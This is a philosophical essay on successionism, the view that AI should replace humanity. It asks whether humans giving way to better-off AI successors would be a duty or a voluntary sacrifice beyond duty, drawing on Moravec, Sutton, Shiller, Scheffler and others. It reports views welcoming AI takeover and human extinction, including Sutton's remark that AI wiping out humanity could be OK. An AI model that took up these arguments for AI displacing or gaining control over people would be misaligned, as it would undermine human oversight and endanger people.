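# Giving way to AI successors as a voluntary sacrifice beyond duty

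## The proposal that humanity give way, and the idea of acts beyond duty

Successionism is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) ought to replace humanity, or that it would be good if it did. Successionists look forward to AI successors, beings that would take humanity's place as the main inhabitants or rulers of the future and whose lives or civilisation would be better than ours. They conclude that humans should give way by voluntarily leaving the future to these beings.

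One answer to successionism accepts much of it but resists the claim that humanity should give way. It holds that giving way could be admirable but is optional, and that only those who choose the sacrifice may make it. Moral philosophers call good acts that go beyond duty supererogatory. The standard example is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. Whether giving way to AI could also be supererogatory depends on who would give up what, for whom, and under what pressure. The people who have proposed giving way do not all mean the same thing by it.

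### Who has proposed it

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made an early and influential statement of the idea in *Mind Children* (1988). He foresaw a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and welcomed the prospect because human culture would live on in machines, without needing human bodies or genes. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, the synopsis of a sequel that appeared ten years later, he argued that the machines are our children, so we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made a similar suggestion in 1994, according to *AI Successors Worth Creating?*. That commentary responds to the philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, who in 2024 proposed AI successors as a kind of insurance in case a pandemic or runaway climate change wiped out humanity,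 so their proposal does not involve humans giving way.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by trial, error and reward), defends giving way to AI on the grounds that designed minds are the next great stage of the universe after stars, planets and life, and that humans should be proud to have produced them. He also thinks that nobody can prevent succession. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. Later in the same conversation he said he wanted any change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". That wish is hard to reconcile with his argument, because if AI successors will get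 the Earth whatever anyone decides, humans can accept the loss gracefully but have little left to give up voluntarily.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argued at a party in July 2015 that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that life can spread through the galaxy only in digital form. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, describes the argument in *Life 3.0* (2017). Page accused Elon Musk of being "specieist" for treating some forms of life as inferior merely because they run on silicon. Musk told a jury about the insult in April 2026, during his lawsuit against the AI company OpenAI, as Roytburg reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). He added that Page thought it would be fine for AI to wipe out all humans so long as AI survived, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony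 at OpenAI trial*. Tegmark's account confirms the insult, but the remark about extinction rests on the memory of Musk, who had long since fallen out with Page.

In 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held meetings devoted to the idea. One, described in Futurism's *Perchance to Dream*, brought company founders and philosophers to a San Francisco mansion. Another, in September, was a "Worthy Successor" symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Faggella holds that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe and that humanity may not be its best carrier. He has also drawn up criteria for which AI would deserve that role. A researcher from a large AI company told the Vox reporter over drinks that he could accept human extinction, because AI trained on human writing would keep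 something of the human spirit alive.

Others reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, trusts in the universe's tendency to produce ever more intelligent systems. The cosmologist Martin Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone, and in the full title of their interview, *Martin Rees*, Faggella adds that we should step aside if the machines are conscious. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that humans should make room for artificial creatures with better lives. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, told the Wall Street Journal that people with such views are few but very well placed, in remarks reproduced in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

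Hardly any successionists describe giving way as a gift. Vox found some arguing that it is wrong to keep the machines down. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* summarises a talk in which Sutton said that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical. Even if he is right, a duty not to enslave AI beings does not amount to a duty to leave them the Earth, much as a landlord can owe a tenant decent treatment without owing him the house.

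Critics suspect that people are drawn to the proposal for comfort rather than out of self-sacrifice. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a forum post from October 2025, predicts that people will adopt ideologies that present replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable because they relieve the pain of thinking about AI's risks. A comforting belief can still be true, but the suspicion is a good reason to examine the claim that replacement is heroic before accepting it.

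### Four forms of giving way

"Bowing out" could mean accepting death, having no children, ceding control, or not resisting. These differ in what they destroy, and an objection to one may not apply to another.

People who accept death for the sake of AI successors need not end their lineages, meaning their lines of descendants. If a grandmother died this way, her grandchildren would survive her. But if everyone alive accepted death together, every lineage would end too.

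Having no children ends a person's family line without cutting any life short. One childless couple makes no difference to the survival of the species, but if all couples had no children, humanity would end about a century later without any killing. Lanier has heard AI researchers complain that people with children become too committed to the human species. This suggests that some successionists see attachment to a family line as a greater obstacle to giving way than fear of death.

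People can cede control and still live and have descendants. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Moravec described "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race": robots do the work, taxes on robot companies pay everyone a pension, and people live much as hunter-gatherers did in a good climate, with more entertainment. Moravec's retired humans keep a good deal of power because they still vote and use the vote to hold the robot companies to their obligations. In a fuller surrender, people would also give up the vote and then depend on the goodwill of their AI successors for everything else, including their safety. Moravec expected the machines to look after us only "for a while".

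Not resisting is an omission, in which humans decline to stop AI successors from gaining power. It does not by itself end any life or lineage, and what follows depends on the successors. The result may look like Moravec's retirement if they are kind, but if they are not, people who chose not to resist will have tacitly accepted death. The Wall Street Journal's writer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. He answered that it would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Not resisting is also the easiest form of giving way to fall into by accident. A person who never thinks about AI does not resist it either, but that person has made no sacrifice.

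*AI Successors Worth Creating?* distinguishes a "malignant" extinction, in which humanity disappears along with its members, from a "benign" one, in which the individuals survive by becoming posthuman. If people could move into machines and remain themselves, humanity could end without anyone dying. The commentary describes as less than persuasive the philosophical assumptions behind the most radical version, in which people survive as unconscious AI. People who stay human would still face the losses already described.

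### Urmson's soldier

The word "supererogation" comes from the Latin for paying out more than is due. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) traces it to the parable of the Good Samaritan in the Latin New Testament. Catholic theologians built a doctrine on it that divided God's instructions into precepts, which bind everyone, and counsels for those who wanted to be perfect, such as selling all one's goods and giving the money to the poor. Luther and Calvin rejected the doctrine because they held that no human being can do even all that duty requires, let alone more. The subject received little attention for centuries after the Reformation, until the philosopher J. O. Urmson revived it in a secular form in his 1958 essay "Saints and Heroes".

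Urmson imagined a squad of soldiers practising with live hand grenades. One man drops a grenade near the others, and a soldier throws himself on it and dies shielding them. Urmson thought that moral theory had no place for this act, because it traditionally sorted acts into duties, wrongs and matters of indifference, such as whether to eat mint or vanilla ice cream. The soldier's act is plainly not wrong, and no one could be indifferent to it. Archer's *Heroic Supererogation* gives Urmson's two reasons why it is not a duty either: nobody could reasonably demand it of the soldier, and nobody could blame him if he had stayed where he was.

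A dangerous act can still be a duty. Urmson also described a doctor who stays with his patients in a plague-stricken city when most doctors would flee. The doctor is a hero, but his position obliges him to stay.

Philosophers now call an act obligatory if it would be wrong not to do it, forbidden if it would be wrong to do it, and permissible if it is not forbidden. Obligatory acts are therefore also permissible. A supererogatory act is permissible but not obligatory, and is morally better than the least that morality demands in the situation. Archer points out that the comparison is with the person's other options at the time, not with duties in general. A small favour can therefore go beyond duty, even though saving a life is sometimes a duty.

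Under this definition, declining to act can have a very bad outcome without being wrong. If the soldier stays put, several people die, yet he has done nothing wrong. The answer to successionism relies on this distinction. A future in which humans keep the Earth might be worse than one in which AI successors have it, and the humans who kept it might still have wronged nobody. Philosophers who believe that people must always choose the best available act deny that choosing a worse one can be permissible.

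### Five tests, and some disputed extras

Giving way must pass five tests to count as supererogatory. Small changes to the grenade story show what each test excludes.

1. It is not a duty. If a heavy steel lid lay within reach and the soldier could cover the grenade without risk, he would have to do it, and doing it would be nothing extra.
2. It is not forbidden. Suppose that he alone knew how to stop a second, larger explosion in a nearby barracks. By dying on the grenade he would abandon people who depended on him.
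3. It does good. If the grenade is a dud, his death saves nobody, however brave he was.
4. What he gives is his to give. Pushing a comrade onto the grenade would protect the rest of the squad just as well, and it would be a killing.
5. He chooses it freely. With an officer's pistol at his back, the others survive all the same, but he has not made them a gift.

Archer reports growing agreement that supererogatory acts are optional and better than the minimum, which yields the tests about duty, prohibition and doing good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the act must be voluntary, and that forcing anyone to perform one would be absurd, even for enormous benefits. The test about ownership is a special case of the test about prohibition, since giving away what belongs to someone else is usually wrong. It is separate here because talk of "humanity" stepping aside makes it easy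 to move from one person's sacrifice to everybody's.

A person can choose an act freely while being mistaken about what morality requires. Many heroes insist that they only did their duty, but on the encyclopedia's account their acts may still be supererogatory. Likewise, a successionist who gave way believing that morality demanded it could have done more than morality demanded.

Theorists dispute whether an act must meet three further conditions to be supererogatory. One is an altruistic intention, which the philosopher David Heyd includes in his definition and others leave out. This condition would matter here because people could give way out of disgust with their own species. The Wall Street Journal essay attributed a distaste for the human body to the "cheerful apocalyptics". AI successors would get the same resources whatever the motive, but on Heyd's definition giving way would be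 supererogatory only if the intention were altruistic.

Another is cost to the agent, which the encyclopedia takes to be part of every supererogatory act, even if the cost is slight. Archer thinks that sacrifice explains the heroic cases well but doubts that it explains all the others. Many people who hid Jews from the Nazis said afterwards that they could not have forgiven themselves for doing otherwise, so it is not obvious that even these heroes were worse off than if they had refused. Similarly, if the AI researcher who told Vox "I'm okay with it" prefers a future of AI successors to a human one, it is hard to say how much he would be sacrificing. A 2023 definition that the encyclopedia cites requires the act to be better for some beneficiary than a permissible alternative, and at least as good as every permissible alternative that costs the agent no more. By that definition, dying for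 AI successors is not supererogatory if signing over some land would have helped them more.

The last disputed condition is praiseworthiness, and the case for leaving it out looks strong. Supererogation is a property of acts, whereas praise is given to people, and we often praise people for doing a hard duty, as with the plague doctor.

### A peaceful AI civilisation

The rest of the argument can use a single case. Suppose that a peaceful AI civilisation lives alongside ours, and there is credible evidence that its members are better off than humans. They would flourish even more if humans left them the land, energy and minerals that people now use, but they will not take these by force.

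The machines' refusal to use force matters most, because without it humans would be facing a threat and giving way would be a surrender. The evidence about welfare means accepting, for the time being, the successionists' view that machines can have good lives and that these ones do. The competition for the Earth's resources rules out the easy settlement Moravec forecast in 1994, in which the unrestrained machines go into space, where there is plenty of room, and humans keep the Earth.

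The humans in this case could give way in any of the four forms, with different results. Accepting death would free the resources at once, while having no children would free them over about a century. If people ceded control and went on living, the AI civilisation would manage the Earth but would still have to set part of it aside to feed and house them. Not resisting would mean letting the AI civilisation obtain whatever it could without force, for example by purchase or treaty.

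A soldier who throws himself on a grenade saves comrades who would otherwise die. The case for humanity's sacrifice is weaker in this respect, because the AI civilisation is already doing well and would only do better. The sacrifice would also be much larger. The soldier commits only himself, but if the AI civilisation gains much only when nearly everyone leaves, one volunteer achieves very little, and a sacrifice large enough to succeed may have to include people who never volunteered.

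## Why a better outcome need not be a duty

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) gives the most careful argument for something close to the view that humans ought to leave the Earth to the peaceful AI civilisation if it would make better use of the planet. Shiller stops short of calling this a duty, and it matters a great deal whether he could have called it one.

### Shiller's argument

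Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in whatever morally relevant ways they choose. Artificial creatures could then fall in love, feel joy, write novels full of self-doubt and have free will in whatever sense humans have it. He also assumes that leaving out human failings will be comparatively easy. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made them happy, which is why people grow frail, want things they cannot have and treat one another cruelly. A designer need not copy these failings. Shiller admits that the possibility of conscious machines is the most controversial of his assumptions, and he does not try to defend it fully.

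His moral premise is the Future Beneficence Principle: we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we would have to give up comparatively little, even if our choice changes who will exist. The last clause addresses the non-identity problem. A large change of policy alters who meets whom and which children they have. If we burn all the coal, the people who later suffer from the heat would not have existed otherwise, so we have not made them worse off. Most people still think that burning it would be wrong. Shiller infers that what matters is how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. If we must not choose a future with less well-being for a small gain, he sees no good reason to deny that we should give up a little to choose one with more. He adds that almost every large policy both harms and benefits the far future, so if only the harms counted, we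 could hardly do anything.

Shiller argues that human lives fall well short of the best possible lives, and that the land, energy and raw materials that sustain them are finite. Artificial creatures could live much better lives on the same resources. Shiller concludes that once people can design such creatures, people should bring the human race to an end and devote the resources to its replacements.

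His argument requires that the burden on humans be small, so he has to show that humanity could end in relative comfort. He rules out force and suicide, and imagines each generation having artificial children instead of natural ones, or being much smaller than the last. He thinks the final humans need not despair, since they would have one another and their artificial children for company. Of the four forms of giving way, his argument therefore supports having no children, but not accepting death.

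Shiller also answers the objection that hardship gives life its depth. He replies that designers could build in the right amount, and that it would be remarkable if evolution had already produced it. He grants that medicine might cure many human failings, but thinks that starting from scratch is probably easier and that even perfected humans would need farmland. For those who value diversity, he suggests keeping a token number of humans in small communities. Humans would then not go extinct, which suggests that his main objection is to how much of the Earth they use.

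He calls replacement "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but writes that he is "neither affirming nor denying that we have a moral obligation" to bring it about. He allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave people free to choose what kind of children to have.

This modesty is hard to maintain because Shiller supported his principle by comparing it with the rule against ruining the future for our own gain, and breaking that rule is wrong, not just less than decent. If the two principles must be accepted or rejected together, declining to improve the future should be wrong too. Reproductive autonomy might distinguish the two cases, since nobody has a comparable right to pollute. Mogensen (2019) also argues in *Staking our future* that a woman who could have a better-off child by waiting to conceive might do better to wait, but it does not follow that she must.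 An opponent of successionism could therefore accept that a world of AI successors would be better, and that bringing it about would be good, but still hold that refusing is not wrong.

### The paradox of supererogation

A successionist who wants a duty can try to get one by adding a single step:

1. In the case of the peaceful AI civilisation, giving way is the morally best thing that humans can do.
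2. The morally best act available is always a duty.
3. So giving way is a duty.

The same reasoning would imply that Urmson's soldier did no more than his duty. Philosophers call this puzzle the paradox of supererogation, and they call the supposed link between the best act and duty the good-ought tie-up.

The link between the better outcome and duty is appealing. Dorsey (2013), in *The Supererogatory, and How to Accommodate It*, quotes a version by the philosopher James Dreier. In Dreier's version, morality is a matter of the reasons one has from the moral point of view, and from there everything favours the generous act and nothing counts against it, so it is hard to see how refusing could be all right.

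The idea that we have a duty to bring about the better outcome gets some of its appeal from an ambiguity in the word "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts "You ought to see the current Caravaggio exhibition", which is advice, with "You ought to attend the next faculty meeting", which may be an order. People also use "ought" impersonally, as when they say that it ought to be nice weather for the picnic. Perhaps the Earth ought to hold the happiest beings it can in this impersonal sense. Showing that a particular couple must go without children to bring that about would take a further argument.

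Still, anyone who thinks that giving way is optional has to explain why duty stops where it does. The explanation must also fit the steel lid in the grenade story, since the soldier would have had to save his comrades if he could have done so without sacrificing anything. As Dorsey shows, this rules out the easiest explanation, that our only duty is to do something good enough. If letting the comrades die is good enough when saving them would kill the soldier, it is also good enough when he could save them without sacrificing anything.

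### Five ways to break the tie

John Rawls wrote that acts beyond duty would normally be duties "were it not for the loss or risk involved for the agent himself". On this account, the humans beside the AI civilisation may stay because they would lose or risk too much by leaving. If they could move to an equally good planet without loss or risk, they would have a duty to do so.

If people are exempt from a duty when it would require too great a loss, their duties will depend on how much they would lose. Someone who has never wanted children loses little by not having any, so she has little claim to an exemption, and someone who is happy for AI to replace humanity has even less. This is not absurd, since we also expect a strong swimmer to go in after a drowning child before anyone else does. But it means giving way could be optional for some people and a duty for others. We also need to know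 how large a loss must be to cancel a duty when the good at stake is enormous.

Joseph Raz explained the freedom to decline a better outcome as a permission to set reasons aside. Suppose a couple read the evidence about the AI civilisation and agree that, on balance, the reasons favour having no children, but they follow their own hopes and have a daughter. On Raz's account, they have not misjudged the balance of reasons. They used a second-order permission, one about which reasons to act on, to leave some of those reasons out. The encyclopedia bases this permission on a person's freedom to pursue her own goals.

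This is attractive here because the permission is not weighed against the benefits, so adding more happy machines does not automatically override it. But the permission must have limits. If the AI civilisation would perish without a small strip of desert that nobody used, humans could not simply decline to think about the matter. Dorsey points out that Raz can account for cases like the steel lid only if the permission depends on a large enough sacrifice. The size of the sacrifice then matters again, and perhaps the size of the benefit too.

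Douglas Portmore, following Joshua Gert, distinguishes a reason's power to make an act a duty (requiring strength) from its power to make an act permissible (justifying strength). In the peaceful-AI case, the successors' welfare is a moral reason that might require humans to leave. A woman's wish to go on living is not a moral reason. It can justify her staying but cannot make staying her duty, so she may either stay or leave. If her self-interest could also make staying a duty, volunteering to leave might be wrong.

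Dorsey objects with two cases. Gus has inherited some money. He could buy a car, which would let him see much more of his partner in a distant town, or give the money to Oxfam and save ten people from death. Giving it away seems to be beyond duty, so his interest in the car must be strong enough to justify not saving ten lives. Stan wants the same car for the same reason, and he can get the money by beating up Jerry, who has just inherited some. Beating Jerry up would be permissible if it were the only way to save ten people, so the reason not to beat him is no stronger than the reason to save ten people. But then Stan's interest in the car, which is as strong as Gus's, should justify the beating.

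The same reasoning applies, uncomfortably, to humanity. If the human interest in the Earth is strong enough to justify withholding a vast benefit from the AI civilisation, it also seems strong enough to justify robbing that civilisation, as long as robbing it does less damage than withholding the benefit.

Dorsey thinks the result so incredible that he rejects both Portmore's account and Raz's. A less drastic response is that Stan takes what is Jerry's, while Gus only keeps what is his own. Dorsey would call this distinction arbitrary, because the estimate of how bad it is to beat Jerry already includes Jerry's rights. But that estimate came from a case in which the beating saves other people. An ambulance crew may drive through a farmer's fence to reach a dying patient, but not to get home sooner, however much they want to. A person's own interests may excuse her from helping others without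 entitling her to harm them. Humans can use this response only if the Earth is theirs to keep.

Dorsey's own solution is to define an act beyond duty as one that morality requires but that a person may reasonably decline, all things considered. His example is Rose, a comfortable retiree who gives up some of her pleasures to feed and house a struggling family. If he is right, humans could reasonably keep the Earth, but doing so would still be immoral, as successionists claim, so an answer to successionism needs more than his solution.

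Horgan and Timmons, in *Untying a Knot from the Inside Out* (2010), add another role for moral reasons. A reason can give an act merit without making it a duty. They begin with how such choices feel to the person making them. In one example, Olivia could do a kindness by calling a woman named Mary. If she doesn't call and her husband asks why, she can say that she just didn't feel like it. This is an explanation rather than an excuse, because she doesn't need an excuse.

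"I didn't feel like it" sounds worse as a reply to billions of beings whose lives would go better. Most people would expect to hear what humans would have lost by leaving. Horgan and Timmons concentrate on cases in which there was never a presumption of duty, and they call cases in which competing reasons cancel such a presumption "quasi-supererogation". Giving way is probably quasi-supererogatory, since humans who would lose nothing by leaving surely should leave.

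David Heyd denies that there was ever a paradox. In his view, good acts beyond duty have a special value precisely because nobody can demand them. According to the encyclopedia, defenders of this view would find something missing from a world where every good act was a duty and everyone did their duty with ease, namely the liberty to give what one does not owe. They argue that giving and forgiving would lose part of their value if they became duties, just as acting morally would if the police enforced every moral duty.

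Leaving the Earth to AI successors would settle a debt if humans owed it to them and would be a gift if they did not, but the successors would get the same land either way. This makes it difficult to rely on Heyd's view alone. Being freely given may make a gift more valuable, but a successionist can doubt that this makes up for all the gifts that people never give. The encyclopedia concedes that philosophers who justify supererogation in this way have no easy way to tell where duty ends.

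### The case that nothing goes beyond duty

Other philosophers keep the tie-up and give up supererogation. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, do so most directly. Kagan (1982) states their position: people must make the largest contribution they can to the overall good, counting their own well-being along with everyone else's, and there is no limit to the sacrifices that morality can require. For utilitarians, who measure the good by well-being, humans in the peaceful-AI case must go if AI successors would gain more than humans would lose. If the successors would gain less, it would be wrong to volunteer, and people have a choice only if the gains and losses are exactly equal.

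*Supererogation and Doing the Best One Can* (Zimmerman, 1993) shows that people could have a duty always to do their best and still be able to exceed their duty, provided that some values bear on duty and others do not. For example, staying and giving way to AI successors might be equally good on the values that bear on duty, while giving way was better on the rest. Zimmerman thinks that anyone who believes in supererogation has to divide values in some such way. But he does not justify any particular division, and he says there is very good reason to reject common opinion about which acts are supererogatory.

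Susan Hale, whose argument the encyclopedia summarises, holds that supposedly optional good acts are really imperfect duties, which leave some choice about when and how to fulfil them. In her view, only a competing duty can excuse a person from one. Nobody has a duty to herself to take a pleasant holiday, so she should spend the money on relieving suffering in Africa instead. By the same reasoning, humans could not keep the Earth merely because they enjoy it, though parents might keep enough of it to bring up the children they already have. Horgan and Timmons reply that Hale focuses too much on saints and heroes and overlooks people like Olivia. They may be right about small favours such as a phone call, but giving way is a heroic case, and we can learn little about it from such favours.

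Fritts and Miller's *Must we be perfect?* (2020) makes the broadest attack on supererogation. They begin by arguing that none of the main moral theories has a natural place for it. For Kant, acts have moral worth only when people do them from duty, so an act beyond duty could not have any. Some virtue ethicists compare acting well with hitting a target, and suggest that an act can be better than a hit requires. Fritts and Miller ask why anything short of the best act should count as a hit.

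Fritts and Miller then turn to the intuition that people may do less than their best. Psychologists have found that most people rate themselves above average in many ways, and that people behave worse after behaving well, or even after imagining it. Since almost everyone falls short, people compare themselves with the average person and lower the standard to match. Fritts and Miller also think their view is simpler, because it treats obligation as the top of the moral scale, whereas believers in supererogation have to draw a line partway up and explain why it belongs there.

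Their view is less harsh than it sounds, because a person can fail in her duty without deserving blame, for instance if she did not know better or the demand was extreme. If giving way is the best act, then on this view a couple who had a child alongside the AI civilisation would be acting wrongly, but perhaps nobody could blame them.

The psychological evidence explains why people excuse themselves, but it does less to explain Urmson's verdict on the soldier, which excuses someone else. Even the comrades, whose lives were at risk if he stayed where he was, would hardly say that he owed them his life. The suspicion of bias is stronger in the peaceful-AI case, since every human who concludes that humans may stay has an interest in that conclusion. Simplicity alone is not enough to justify a demand, since the simplest tax would take everything and nobody would choose it for that reason.

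Even if Fritts and Miller are right, it would not follow that humans have a duty to give way. They deny that an act is better in proportion to its results. Someone who spends an hour tutoring a struggling student, they say, need not be doing worse than someone who works for an hour and gives the wages to fight malaria. Someone who shares their view could think that the best thing humans can do is bring up their children well on the planet they have. The evidence in the peaceful-AI case is about which outcome would be best, and only a consequentialist can infer the best act directly from that.

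### Putting a number on the exemption

If the sacrifice a duty requires can release people from it, it should be possible to say how much sacrifice releases them from doing how much good. Scheffler proposes a rule for this in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1994). He begins by restating Bernard Williams's complaint that people care about their families and projects quite independently of how much these matter to the world as a whole, yet a consequentialist may attend to them only in strict proportion to that value. Scheffler answers with a prerogative, which permits each person to give her own interests extra weight.

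Scheffler lets each person multiply her own losses by some fixed amount before comparing them with the good she could do. He rejects the alternative of a protected zone, in which people would do their best for the world half the time and whatever they liked the other half, because it would divide everyone into a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist. A person may also waive the extra weight and do what is best, and Scheffler calls such a willing sacrifice supererogatory.

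Let C be what a person would lose by giving way, let G be the overall good lost if she refuses, and let M be the multiplier. Then refusing is permissible when

G ≤ M × C.

Scheffler gives no value for M, and all the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose that M is 1,000, so that people may count their own losses a thousand times over, and that a person who accepts death would lose 50 years of life. She may then refuse if no more than 50,000 life-years are at stake. Now suppose that if humans left, the Earth could support ten billion additional AI successors for 100,000 years, or 10¹⁵ successor life-years. If 8 billion humans refuse to leave, each one's share of the loss is 125,000 life-years. That is two and a half times the limit, so refusing becomes wrong. Strictly, G should be net of the refuser's own 50 years, but the correction is too small to change the result.

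A larger multiplier raises the number of successors needed to produce this result but doesn't prevent it, because a person has only one life to lose and the number of successors has no obvious limit.

| Successor life-years withheld by all humans | Each person's share | Smallest M that permits refusal at a cost of 50 life-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 12,500 | 250 |
| 10¹⁵ | 125,000 | 2,500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 12.5 million | 250,000 |
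| 10²⁰ | 12.5 billion | 250 million |

Andreas Mogensen has made the same point about human descendants. According to Southan's *Summary: Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen argues that people could put themselves first only if they weighed their own lives a hundred million times as heavily as a future life. That weighting is very hard to defend if future people are much like us.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill propose a principle that leads in the same direction. It requires people to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high, no serious prohibition stands in the way and the personal cost is comparatively minor. Charlotte Unruh rejects the underlying view that everyone has a duty to make the world as good as possible unless the cost releases them. She holds that the duty to help is limited from the start, and cites David Wiggins, for whom a beneficent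 person helps this neighbour or that cause and is not trying to increase the total amount of good. If she is right, nobody has a duty to hand the Earth to whoever would be happiest on it, so no multiplier is needed to limit that duty. *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity*, which defends the principle against her, makes the point that good people want to act well, and not just to discharge their duties. That would be true even if Unruh were right, so a human who owed the AI civilisation nothing might still have most reason to leave.

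### A cap, a right, or one claim at a time

Scheffler himself asked whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them, however high the stakes. If death is one of them, no one could be obliged to die for AI successors, however many there were. But a person could then let a billion others die to save himself, which many people would find hard to accept. A limit on required sacrifice is easier to defend when the beneficiaries are in no danger. AI successors who are already doing well would only miss the chance to do better, so one could limit what people must give up to improve comfortable lives without limiting what they must give up to rescue others. Having no children or ceding control might still fall below that limit, depending on how much people would lose, and could then become a duty if the AI civilisation were large enough.

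Mulgan (1997), in *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory*, replaces the fixed multiplier in a different way, by letting the relation between costs and reasons vary. For example, one could multiply small losses by ten and the loss of a life by a million. A person could then refuse to die for any gain of up to 50 million life-years, but an AI civilisation that lasted long enough would exceed this higher limit too.

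A right to refuse a sacrifice does not depend on how large the sacrifice is. A healthy woman may keep both kidneys without proving that she would miss one, and reproduction seems at least as much her own affair. But a right to choose without being forced does not make every choice morally permissible. People have a right to vote for a racist, for example, but it is wrong to do so. To make refusal permissible, reproductive autonomy would have to be the kind of right that gives what Shiller called "final moral license". Even then, it would cover decisions about having children much better than control of the Earth's resources, so it offers little protection to people who refuse to cede that control.

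In *Future people*, Mulgan (2006) defends reproductive freedom without treating it as basic. He thinks simple consequentialism would abolish it, and proposes that people instead follow a system of rules chosen for its good results. In ordinary circumstances, such rules would leave couples free to decide about children. It is less clear that they would if people lived alongside a happier AI civilisation, because its welfare would also count in choosing the rules.

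The case for a duty to leave grows with the number of successors only if their gains are added together. Scheffler recalls Rawls's charge that utilitarians treat the gains and losses of many people as if they all fell within a single life. One can instead compare claims person by person. If a woman would lose 50 years of life by leaving and each successor would gain two, her claim is stronger than any one of theirs, even if there are a trillion of them. This comparison is harder with successors who would exist only if humans left, because each would gain a whole life, but if humans stayed, none would exist to miss it. Applied strictly, the method also has awkward results elsewhere, such as requiring a doctor to save one patient from death instead of a million from blindness.

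### How much one refusal withholds

The figure of 125,000 life-years comes from dividing the loss equally among all humans. Some philosophers limit duties of aid in a similar way, by asking what each person would have to do if everyone did their part. Southan reports that this has the opposite effect for the far future, because the future becomes more valuable, and each person's share grows, if we assume that every later generation will also do its part. The calculation for the AI civilisation has the same fault, since it counts against each refuser the land that her family would go on occupying for 100,000 years.

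A woman who refuses to die keeps her share of the Earth for 50 years, not 100,000. If the resources of 8 billion humans would support ten billion successors, her share would support 1.25 of them, or about 63 successor life-years over that time. The figure should be somewhat higher, because she uses up oil and ore that cannot be replaced, but it is still far below 50,000. On these numbers, almost any prerogative would allow her to refuse.

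Having a child withholds more, though not vastly more. A child who lives for 80 years uses resources that would have supported another 100 successor life-years. The total reaches 125,000 only if the parents are also responsible for what their grandchildren and every later generation use, even though each generation could decide to give way itself.

The calculation includes the difference that each refusal makes, so this is not the excuse of a polluter who says that his own car makes no difference. A driver still does wrong if his unnecessary trip does more harm than the multiplier allows.

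The figures change if AI successors gain only when nearly everyone has left, for instance because they cannot rebuild a continent around scattered towns. Someone who refuses early then withholds almost nothing, since plenty of others are staying anyway, but the last holdout withholds nearly the whole gain for as long as he stays. Over 50 years that is about 500 billion successor life-years, and only a multiplier of ten billion would let him stay. With any smaller multiplier, he would have a duty to leave because everyone before him had been generous. That seems unfair to him, and a cap or a right would prevent it.

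## What people would give up, and duties that might forbid it

Many arguments for letting humans keep the Earth depend on what people would lose by leaving it. The only figure given so far for that loss is 50 years of life, for someone who accepts death. People who give way in other ways would lose different things, and some may lose nothing. A large sacrifice can also be wrong if making it breaks a duty.

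### What counts as a sacrifice

In *Saints, Heroes and Moral Necessity* (2015), Archer uses cases like the following to show that a sacrifice is a loss compared with what a person could have had, whatever she had before. A mugging victim who hands over his money to avoid being beaten and robbed anyway ends up poorer, but he has sacrificed nothing, because his only alternative was worse. A woman who wins a cash prize and gives part of it to charity does make a sacrifice, although she ends the day richer than she began it. In *Supererogation, Sacrifice and The Limits of Duty* (2016), Archer makes this a condition of self-sacrifice, requiring that the act leave the agent worse off overall than some available alternative would have.

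Unlike the mugger's victim, humans in the peaceful-AI case could keep what they have, so they would lose something by leaving the Earth, even if trade with the AI civilisation had already made them richer than any earlier generation.

Archer also describes a weaker kind of sacrifice, which he takes from the philosopher Vanessa Carbonell. A person makes one when she loses something that nothing else replaces, even if she is better off overall. The footballer Lionel Messi left Argentina and his family as a boy to join Barcelona's youth team. He called this a sacrifice, and the word seems right even if he gained far more than he lost.

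It is less clear what makes an alternative "available". Raoul Wallenberg, a Swedish businessman who helped save up to a hundred thousand Hungarian Jews, told a friend worried about his safety, "I have no choice." Archer takes such remarks literally. If Wallenberg's character ruled out going home to Stockholm, he had no better alternative and so made no sacrifice. This is hard to accept about a man who was arrested by the Soviet army in 1945 and never came home. It seems better to count everything he was physically able to do as available. Otherwise the most devoted successionists would count as giving up the least.

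### The successionist who seems to lose nothing

Devotion makes it hard to call an act self-sacrifice, even if the person could have acted otherwise. On one common theory of welfare, the best life for a person is the one she would most want if she knew all the facts. Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, pointed out that this theory rules out self-sacrifice. Anyone who acts freely and with full knowledge does what she most wants, so by this theory she does what is best for herself.

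His example was a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. He cannot afford it, so he arranges his own death to have his life insurance pay. He has plainly given up a great deal, yet the theory implies that he has acted in his own interest. The same would be true of Clara, a hypothetical successionist who at 40 wants above all for the AI civilisation to flourish and accepts death to make room for it.

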